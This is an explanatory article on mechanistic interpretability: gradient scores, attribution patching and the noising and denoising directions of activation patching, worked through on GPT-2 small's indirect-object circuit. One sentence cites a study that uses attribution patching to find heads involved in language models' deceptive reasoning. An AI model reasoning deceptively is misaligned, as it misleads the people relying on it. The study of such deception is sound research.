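# What it means for a component of a neural network to be important: sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

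## What does it mean to say that a part of a neural network matters?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A study usually takes one behaviour, such as filling in the right name at the end of a sentence, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Researchers call these parts important, but they measure importance in several ways. Some compute how steeply the output changes with a part's activity, some delete the part and measure how much the behaviour degrades, and some copy the part's value from one run of the network into another. These methods measure different things, so the same part can score high on one and near zero on another.

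### A transformer as a running total

The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so a token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it takes a linear projection of the total as its input, and "writes to" the stream when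 it adds its output. After the last layer, the network rescales the total and takes its dot product with one fixed vector per vocabulary token to get the logits.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position in the text at a time. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side, and each head computes, for a given position, a set of weights over that position and the ones before it. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights: it takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds there and adds a projection of the mix to the present position. Programmers usually write all the heads of a layer as one matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and adding up the results. A single head is therefore a component, a part whose output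 one can change on its own. So is an MLP layer or a single neuron. Leaving the rescaling aside, the stream at the last position comes to:

final total = starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

Working out how much each term in this sum adds to the right answer's logit doesn't settle importance, because the terms depend on one another. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 stays in the sum to the end, and it also enters the input of every later layer and changes what those layers add. An early head can therefore determine which name the model outputs without writing anything that resembles a name.

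### The task and the metric

To say that a component matters for a behaviour, we need a number that measures the behaviour, called the metric. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause solves it.

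Their main metric was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent, and most of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference leaves out those other words, which removes a good deal of noise but also hides some effects. For example, a component that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name, but it scores zero because the logit difference doesn't change.

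GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again as the test case, and the model got 79.7 per cent of the prompts right. The difference from 99.3 per cent presumably comes from different prompts or a different way of counting a success.

### Clean input, corrupted input, intervention

When a network processes a sentence, much of its computation has nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Researchers control for this by comparing a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, with a corrupted input that is as similar as possible but on which it does not. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in the clean sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name recurs and there is no single right answer.

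*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other corruptions for the same task, and the choice among them determines what an experiment can find. Suppose the corrupted sentence changes only the last clause, to "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". A name now occurs twice in both sentences. A component that detects only whether a name is repeated will have the same output on both, so swapping one output for the other changes nothing and the component looks unimportant. If the corrupted sentence is the one with three names instead, the same component may turn out to matter a great deal.

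A component's activation is its output on a given input. To intervene on an activation is to overwrite it partway through a run and let everything after it compute as usual. Judea Pearl describes the general form of this operation in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). He represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, and writes do(X = x) for replacing the equation for X with the constant x while leaving the other equations alone. In his example, someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry, but not if they turned it on themselves.

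Observing a component inside a network may likewise not show how much effect it has. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) has an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention equally sharply, which might suggest that both do something specific. Only one had a large effect when it was ablated, meaning that its output was replaced with a value that carries no information about the current input.

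Ablation also requires choosing what replaces a component's output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant, so they used averages instead. They averaged over the three-name sentences because every IOI sentence repeats a name. An average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name recurs, which is part of what the ablation was meant to remove.

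### The circuit behind the example

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to identify the circuit for IOI, the subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. They sorted these 26 heads into seven groups. Heads are numbered layer.head, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
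| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that following word and produce the same kind of signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
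| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of this normally, but take over when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside this circuit except the MLP layers, the logit difference still reached 87 per cent of its full value. The backup heads surprised them, because they had expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They classed as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

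### What "important" can mean

Take head 9.9, one of the name movers. Someone who wonders whether it is important could have any of these questions in mind:

- Would a very small change to its output change the logit difference? This is sensitivity, and gradients measure it.
- Would the behaviour fail or weaken without it? This is necessity.
- On a corrupted sentence, where nothing favours "Mary", would giving 9.9 its clean output bring the preference for "Mary" back? This is sufficiency.
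- Does 9.9 write the answer into the stream itself, or does it work through later components? This is a question about its direct effect.
- What share of the 3.56 is due to it, given that other heads contribute as well? The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is one way of dividing up the total.

The groups in the table show how the answers can differ. Previous token heads act at the word "went", far from the output position, so they affect the answer through the induction heads and later components. They matter for explaining how the model detects that "John" is the repeated name, but not for identifying which heads produce the answer, since they write nothing that resembles "Mary". The three name movers do write the answer, yet removing all of them barely hurts the network's performance. Removing the direct contribution of the negative name movers increases the logit difference. Whether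 that makes them important to the task or a hindrance to it depends on the question being asked.

Asking what share of a job each component does assumes that there is a total to divide. If two heads can each do the whole job, removing either one alone has no effect on whether it gets done. Measuring importance by removal would therefore give each head a share of zero, even though no other component does the job.

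### Necessary and sufficient, by degrees

In logic, x is sufficient for y if y holds in every case where x does, and necessary if y never holds without x. Hardly anything inside a neural network meets that standard. Head 9.9 cannot produce "Mary" if someone scrambles the layers above it, and the model can produce "Mary" by other means. What researchers have in mind when they call a head necessary or sufficient is a weaker, causal notion, and Pearl's paper gives it an exact form. He defines two quantities for a cause x and an effect y:

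Probability of necessity = the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that x and y both occurred

Probability of sufficiency = the probability that y would occur if one brought about x, given that neither x nor y occurred

A test of necessity starts from a case where the effect happened and removes the cause, while a test of sufficiency starts from a case where the effect did not happen and adds the cause.

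Pearl illustrates the difference between necessity and sufficiency with a firing squad of two perfect marksmen, A and B, who shoot if and only if the court orders an execution. The order comes, both fire, and the prisoner dies. If A had not fired, B's bullet would still have killed the prisoner, so the probability that A's shot was necessary is 0. In a case where no order comes and the prisoner lives, he would have died if A had shot anyway, so the probability that A's shot would be sufficient is 1.

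Both quantities can take any value in between. Pearl works through figures, adapted for illustration, on childhood leukaemia in southern Utah and fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. In these figures, 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure died of leukaemia, as did 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. He assumes that radiation never protected anyone and that exposure was unrelated to other causes of the disease. Under these assumptions, the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an exposed child who died would otherwise have lived, is about 37.5 per cent. The probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that an unexposed child who survived would have died if exposed, is about 1.6 in 10,000.

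Pearl also proves that adding an independent alternative cause of y leaves the probability of sufficiency unchanged, while adding an independent obstacle that might block y leaves the probability of necessity unchanged. We should therefore expect low necessity wherever a network has redundant components, and it is little evidence about whether a component can produce y. The name movers and their backups resemble the two marksmen in this respect, except that B fires whether or not A does, while the backup heads contribute little until the name movers are removed.

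To apply these definitions to a network, we treat the clean run as the situation in which the effect occurred and the corrupted run as the one in which it did not. Noising means inserting a component's corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising means inserting its clean value into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is "necessary to maintain" the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is "sufficient to restore" it, and they warn that neither result implies the other. Recent measurements support this warning. One of the heads in the TabPFN study was most necessary at one layer but restored the most at another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small on IOI in both directions, using three random names as the corruption, and the two rankings had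 a correlation of only 0.51.

Pearl needs his assumptions because nobody can observe the same child in Utah both with and without exposure to radiation. With a network, an experimenter can make this comparison by running the same prompt twice and changing one activation. The logit difference is also a number, whereas Pearl's effects either happen or don't, so a head can be partly necessary on a single prompt as well as necessary on some prompts and not on others.

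Tests of necessity still pick up background conditions. Pearl notes that a fire would not have broken out without oxygen in the room, yet nobody explains a fire by citing oxygen. So *HydraHead* (2026) claims too much when it calls a head "causally indispensable" because noising it causes a large drop in the logit difference. The drop shows that the model needs the head's clean value on those prompts, against that corrupted input and with the rest of the network intact.

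The rest of the network includes the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit and let run normally throughout. Ablating the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, so by a plain test of necessity that layer ranks among the most important components in the model. It may well do something that nearly every task needs, though they did not investigate what it does. Ablating all the later MLP layers together also reverses the sign, taking the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, although ablating any one of them does little harm.

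## What does a gradient score say about a component?

Each test of necessity or sufficiency needs its own run of the network. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations when the large language model Chinchilla 70B processes a 1,024-token prompt. Gradients can score all of these activations at once, but they measure something narrower than necessity or sufficiency, and it is easy to read too much into them.

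### Three scores from one gradient

Write a for a component's output on some input and M for the metric. The gradient of M with respect to a, written ∂M/∂a, is a list with one number for each entry of a. Each number is the rate at which M changes as that entry changes, while everything upstream stays as it is and everything downstream responds. If the rate for an entry is 2, raising that entry by 0.01 raises M by about 0.02. Researchers use the gradient in three ways:

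gradient score = size of ∂M/∂a

gradient times activation = a · ∂M/∂a

attribution patching = (a on the corrupted input − a on the clean input) · ∂M/∂a

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Gradient times activation, with its sign reversed, estimates how M would change if the output were set to zero. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes attribution patching as a linear approximation to activation patching, that is, to noising or denoising. The formula above estimates the effect of noising when the gradient comes from the clean run. To estimate the effect of denoising, one takes the gradient from the corrupted run and reverses the order of subtraction.

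Scoring every component this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each input, give the two values of a for every component. The backward pass gives the gradient at every component. It starts at the metric and moves back through the layers, using the chain rule at each one. It multiplies the rates for the layer's outputs by the layer's derivatives to get the rates for the layer's inputs. Each component's score then takes one subtraction and one dot product.

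GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is equivalent to about four forward passes, because a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward ones. Attribution patching therefore takes about 30,000 times less computation.

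All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so at a given position the gradient is the same for each head's output. The raw gradient therefore can't rank heads within a layer. In attribution patching, the ranking within a layer depends only on how much each head's output differs between the two inputs and how well that difference aligns with the shared gradient.

Because the formula is linear, the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers do not add up in this way. A head in layer 8 may differ between the two inputs partly because a head in layer 7 does, and adding their scores would count that part twice.

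### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose M = 5u + v, with u = 0.1 and v = 4. The gradient is 5 for u and 1 for v, so M is more sensitive to u. But u contributes only 0.5 to the total of 4.5, and v contributes 4.

This distinction is older than the study of circuits. It comes from work on attributing a network's output to its input features, such as the pixels of an image. That work distinguished sensitivity from salience, which is how much a feature contributes to the output. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a gradient-only score shows whether increasing a pixel's colour value would raise or lower the predicted probability. Path methods instead divide the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction among the pixels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the goal of attribution as finding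 each feature's contribution. The gradient alone does not give this contribution, even in the example with u and v.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives the correct contributions in that example, 5 × 0.1 and 1 × 4, but it does not solve the problem in a transformer. Before computing the logits, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so doubling the whole stream at that point leaves the logits unchanged. The gradient along the stream's own direction is therefore zero, which makes gradient times activation zero even though the logits depend entirely on the stream. Nanda had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the stream near the last layer, but found that this rescaling ruined the approximation.

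### Where the straight line fails

An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for the different positions into weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one position's score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Researchers call a curve saturated where it is flat.

Suppose a head attends to "Mary" with weight 0.999. The slope of a sigmoid is the weight times one minus the weight, here 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Now suppose that the corrupted input lowers the score by 6.9. The weight drops to 0.5, a fall of about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.001 × 6.9, or 0.007. The estimate is about 70 times too small. Starting from the other end gives an error in the opposite direction:

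| Starting weight | Change in score | Slope | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −6.9 | 0.001 | −0.007 | −0.499 |
| 0.5 | +6.9 | 0.25 | +1.73 | +0.499 |

The second estimate is impossible, since a weight cannot exceed 1. But it is the less harmful mistake for someone looking for important components, because an exact test would soon correct it. An estimate of 0.007 might mean that nobody tests the head.

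Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in the language model Pythia 12B, especially among the keys and queries, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly for each changed key or query, and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

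They also describe false negatives that arise when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through later layers is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the second effect by 10 per cent, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. To counter this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

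A component can also have a large gradient but no effect when patched. If both sentences repeat a name, a component that detects only repetition has the same output on each. Say that output is 3 and the gradient is 2. Then gradient times activation is 6, while attribution patching gives 2 × (3 − 3) = 0, as exact patching does. The logit difference is sensitive to this component, but the component accounts for none of the change in logit difference between the two sentences.

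### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, a method first developed for input features, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from one value to the other:

change in M = (a on the corrupted input − a on the clean input) · average of ∂M/∂a along the line

If only the component in question changes, the average slope over the whole line, multiplied by the size of the change, gives the exact effect of the patch. In practice a few points can be enough. In the attention example, we can divide the drop of 6.9 into five equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each. The slopes are 0.002, 0.008, 0.030, 0.099 and 0.222, and their average is 0.072. Multiplying the unrounded average by 6.9 gives 0.499, which is correct to three decimal places. This estimates the effect of a finite change and depends on both endpoints, so it no longer measures sensitivity.

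Moving one component at a time takes a lot of computation, so researchers often move many together. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares a version that interpolates a layer's activations with a faster one that interpolates the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In the faster version, the rest of the network is also partway to its corrupted state at each point where the slope is measured. The identity therefore no longer holds for each component separately, and the score becomes an average sensitivity over a range of mixed states.

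### Agreement with exact patching

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) computed both gradient scores and exact scores for the connections between components. The gradient scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact scores and were about twice as large on average.

How closely attribution patching agrees with exact patching depends heavily on what one patches. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared the two methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores for some of the models tested. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale.

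| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.391 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.230 |

The first row fits Nanda's earlier results in GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for head outputs, each of which is a small part of the stream, but bad for the whole stream and for the first MLP layer. Nanda thinks this layer works as an extension of the embedding, which would also explain why ablating it does so much damage on IOI. A token's embedding is one of about 50,000 separate vectors, so there is little reason to expect the network to behave linearly between two of them.

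Rezaei Jafari and colleagues get much closer to exact patching by treating the rescaling factors and the slopes of the activation functions as constants in the backward pass. This raises the MLP figure for GPT-2 small to 0.992, but no figure for Qwen2 7B exceeds 0.622.

For attention outputs, agreement falls with model size within each of the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2 families, which suggests that gradients become less reliable as models grow. But the task and the corruption seem to matter at least as much as size. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects, for 14 combinations of model and task. On IOI the error was between 15 and 22 per cent for all five models tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. On factual recall it was between 42 and 69 per cent, and one of the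 smallest models had the largest error. The corruption also differed, with names swapped for IOI and a random token used for factual recall.

Attribution patching approximated the ranking of heads better than the size of their effects. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.35 and 0.72 for heads, which means that exact patching and attribution patching order roughly 68 to 86 per cent of pairs of heads the same way. The 0.72 comes from factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, where the error on the top five was 52 per cent. A good overall ranking can still misplace an important head. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th on IOI by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Wang and colleagues included this head in their circuit as a previous token head, but keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have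 excluded it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch. For neurons, the curvature of the metric through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Kramár and colleagues instead blame the softmax immediately after a key or query. Both accounts can be right, because Zhang and Wang patched neurons and whole head outputs, which do not feed straight into a softmax. Zhang and Wang's correction uses a second backward pass to estimate the curvature along the direction of the patch. It moved head 4.11 up to 12th place and reduced the error in nearly every setting. On IOI in Pythia 410M, however, the changes in activation were so large that a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the correction into five steps brought the error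 down to 18 per cent.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that these errors don't average out over many prompts. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error, and each component's error tended to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. This consistency makes the errors correctable. After measuring the components exactly on some calibration prompts, Zhang and colleagues cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent on new prompts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

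### When the exact scores do worse

All these studies use exact patching as the ground truth and measure how far the gradient departs from it. Mueller and colleagues instead test whether the components that a method ranks highest make a good circuit. They keep the top-ranked connections, set all the others to their values on a counterfactual input, and check how closely the logit difference matches the full model's over a range of circuit sizes. A score of 0 is best, and random rankings score about 0.7.

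On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching scores 0.02, and plain attribution patching and integrated gradients both score 0.03 (lower is better). In Qwen2.5 0.5B, exact patching scores 0.49, plain attribution patching 0.15, and integrated gradients 0.01 or 0.02 depending on the version. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may do worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also tests each connection alone, which doesn't reliably predict what happens when many connections change together. Gradient methods test connections separately too, so this alone can't explain the gap. A gradient ranking can therefore disagree with exact patching and still select a better circuit.

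Integrated gradients had the best results overall in the benchmark, but plain attribution patching did better on the harder set of school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.18, while the two integrated versions scored 0.22 and 0.37 (lower is better). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness, which one team noticed in a competition built on the same benchmark. Some connections had positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others, and the team got some of the best results partly by discarding those connections.

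### What a gradient is good for

To screen components, *AtP* recommends ranking them by their gradient scores and then patching them exactly, from the highest score down, until the effects become small. The exact patching exposes false positives. To look for false negatives, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components, which puts a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning in language models, uses attribution patching to rank heads by the estimated change in the metric when their activations on a deceptive continuation are replaced with those from an honest one. A low rank is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter, since the head may be saturated or may be a backup that is dormant on that input.

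A gradient is also the right measure when the change is small, such as changing an activation slightly to steer a model. For small changes, the error in its estimate shrinks with the square of the change. In the attention example, lowering the score by 0.2 instead of 6.9 gives an estimated fall in the weight of 0.000200 and a true fall of 0.000221. Lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.000100 and 0.000105, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter.

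The same method estimates the effect of a small training step, using the gradient of the metric with respect to a component's weights instead of its output. The backward pass computes this gradient, and its dot product with the change in the weights estimates how much the metric will change. The estimate is good for one small step, but over many steps the gradient changes and has to be recomputed.

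## Why do the two directions of activation patching give different answers?

Attribution patching can approximate either of two exact tests, noising and denoising. Noising runs the network on the clean input and replaces a component's activation with its value on the corrupted input. Denoising does the reverse. A component can rank near the top in one test and score zero in the other, because the rest of the network is in a different state in each.

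### Four runs of the network

To noise a component, a researcher saves its output on the corrupted input, inserts it into a run on the clean input, and recomputes all later layers. To denoise it, they swap the two inputs.

Write Y(input, component value) for the metric, so that Y(clean, corrupted) is the metric on the clean input when the component has its corrupted value. Then:

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

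denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

A large noising effect means the patch broke the behaviour, and a large denoising effect means the patch restored it. Y(clean, clean) and Y(corrupted, corrupted) are ordinary runs, which are the same for every component, so each component needs only two patched runs of its own.

These procedures have other names in the literature. "Resample ablation" usually means noising. "Causal tracing" can mean denoising in general, or only the version of denoising that creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding that term.

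### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a circuit of three components. A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and the metric is C's output. If C computes A AND B, it is 1 only when both are 1, but if it computes A OR B, one of them is enough.

| | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
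| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, A clean | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising effect of A | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, corrupting A breaks the behaviour because C needs both inputs. Restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, corrupting A has no effect because B still provides a 1, while restoring A in the corrupted run restores the behaviour. The same is true of B in each circuit. A researcher who only denoises will therefore miss A and B in an AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss them in an OR circuit.

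Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that transformers contain both structures. An AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one. On IOI, for example, the name movers need both the names and the signal from the S-inhibition heads. An OR can arise when several heads can do the same job, as with the name movers and some of their backups.

### Why a late component can restore everything

In both circuits, C scores 1 in both directions. C comes last, so its clean value already contains the result of everything before it, and A and B no longer matter once that value is inserted. In the extreme case, denoising the residual stream at the final position after the last layer restores the output completely for any behaviour in any model. That result therefore doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour.

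Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising any of the four parts (the two embeddings, the head and the neuron) breaks the behaviour, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Denoising the head doesn't help because the neuron also needs "Peace", which the corrupted prompt doesn't contain.

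Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of parts that everything relevant passes through, while noising identifies the whole circuit. Patching single connections, so that a change reaches only one chosen later component, shows the same difference. Two clean connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, are enough to restore the behaviour. To preserve the behaviour while noising everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean. Denoising restores that connection automatically, because a head with clean input computes a clean output.

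The result also depends on how much the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one. If it replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" remains, and denoising the head now restores "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda advise such small changes for exploration because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

### The interaction

Subtracting one effect from the other gives the difference between the two directions an exact form, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction:

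interaction = noising effect − denoising effect
= Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The interaction for A is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the AND circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR circuit. A positive interaction means the component has more effect when the rest of the network is clean. A negative interaction means it has less, perhaps because the rest of the clean network can produce the output without it.

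Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that transformers produce interactions by design, because the residual stream carries information around every component. For an attention head, this bypass consists of the stream entering the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Patching the head changes its own term in the stream's running total and leaves the bypass unchanged. Later layers process the total with softmaxes, rescaling and MLPs, all nonlinear, so the effect of changing one term depends on the values of the others.

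They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

size of interaction ≤ size of the component's change × size of the bypass's change × greatest curvature

Each change is the difference between the clean and corrupted values. The curvature is the metric's second derivative, or how quickly its slope changes, within the region that the four runs span. As a simple example, let the metric be m × b, where m comes from the component and b from the bypass. The curvature is then 1. Say m is 1 on the corrupted input and 3 on the clean one, and b is 1 and 2:

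denoising effect = 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2

noising effect = 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4

The interaction is 2, which equals the limit of 2 × 1 × 1. If both changes were half as large, the interaction would be 0.5, a quarter as large. If the metric were m + b instead of m × b, both effects would be 2, and there would be no interaction however large the changes were.

The interaction is therefore zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both inputs. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two add up, as they do when the later layers act as a linear function between the four runs. This second condition often holds in Tracr models. Researchers compile these transformers from programs instead of training them, and use them to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input pair. Recovering the right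 circuit in a compiled model may therefore not test whether a method can handle interactions, which seem to be common in trained models.

### One name for two quantities

These effects come from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Its standard term, "natural indirect effect" (NIE), has two meanings. Pearl defined it with everything except the intermediate variable at its baseline value. If the corrupted input is the baseline, this is the denoising effect. Tyler VanderWeele, following James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for the case where everything else has its treated value, which is the noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. A reader who sees "NIE" in a paper on patching needs to check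 which input the patched run started from.

Denoising measures what is called the "pure" effect, but it isolates what the component does no better than noising. Each direction changes only the component and holds the bypass fixed, but at different values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the noising effect as the pure effect plus the interaction, but one can just as well write the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction. If we exchange the labels "clean" and "corrupted", noising becomes the pure effect, apart from its sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it.

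### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching to measure several correlations, including the correlation of 0.51 between the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads on IOI. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
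|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

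The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small make the clearest comparison, since they share a model and a task and differ only in the corruption. The correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 between them. We would expect this from the limit, because more similar prompts produce smaller changes in the component and its bypass.

The explanation for the larger models is less clear. They might have more curvature, or their activations might change more between the two prompts. The correlation also includes the many heads that have almost no effect in either direction, and their order may not mean much. Even so, a correlation of 0.15 means that the list of important heads for IOI in GPT-2 medium depends heavily on the patching direction.

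Using very similar prompts would mostly avoid the problem but hide part of the mechanism. For example, when the two names are swapped, both sentences still repeat a name, and none of the four induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising.

### Interactions between components

The interaction above is between one component and everything else. There is a corresponding quantity for two components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues define by noising them separately and then together:

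effect of noising A and B = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction measures how much A's noising effect grows once B is already corrupted. In the AND circuit, noising A, noising B and noising both all have an effect of 1. Corrupting B therefore removes A's effect, and the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR circuit, noising A or B alone has an effect of 0, and noising both has an effect of 1. A therefore has an effect only once B is corrupted, and the cross-interaction is +1. These signs are the reverse of the earlier ones.

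Cross-interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. On IOI, every S-inhibition head has a negative cross-interaction with every one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads depend on those nine heads' output. On the greater-than task, the second and third MLP layers overlap. Ablating one lowers the metric by 0.374 and ablating the other by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is the remaining 0.216. Adding up the separate scores would understate the layers' joint effect by about a fifth.

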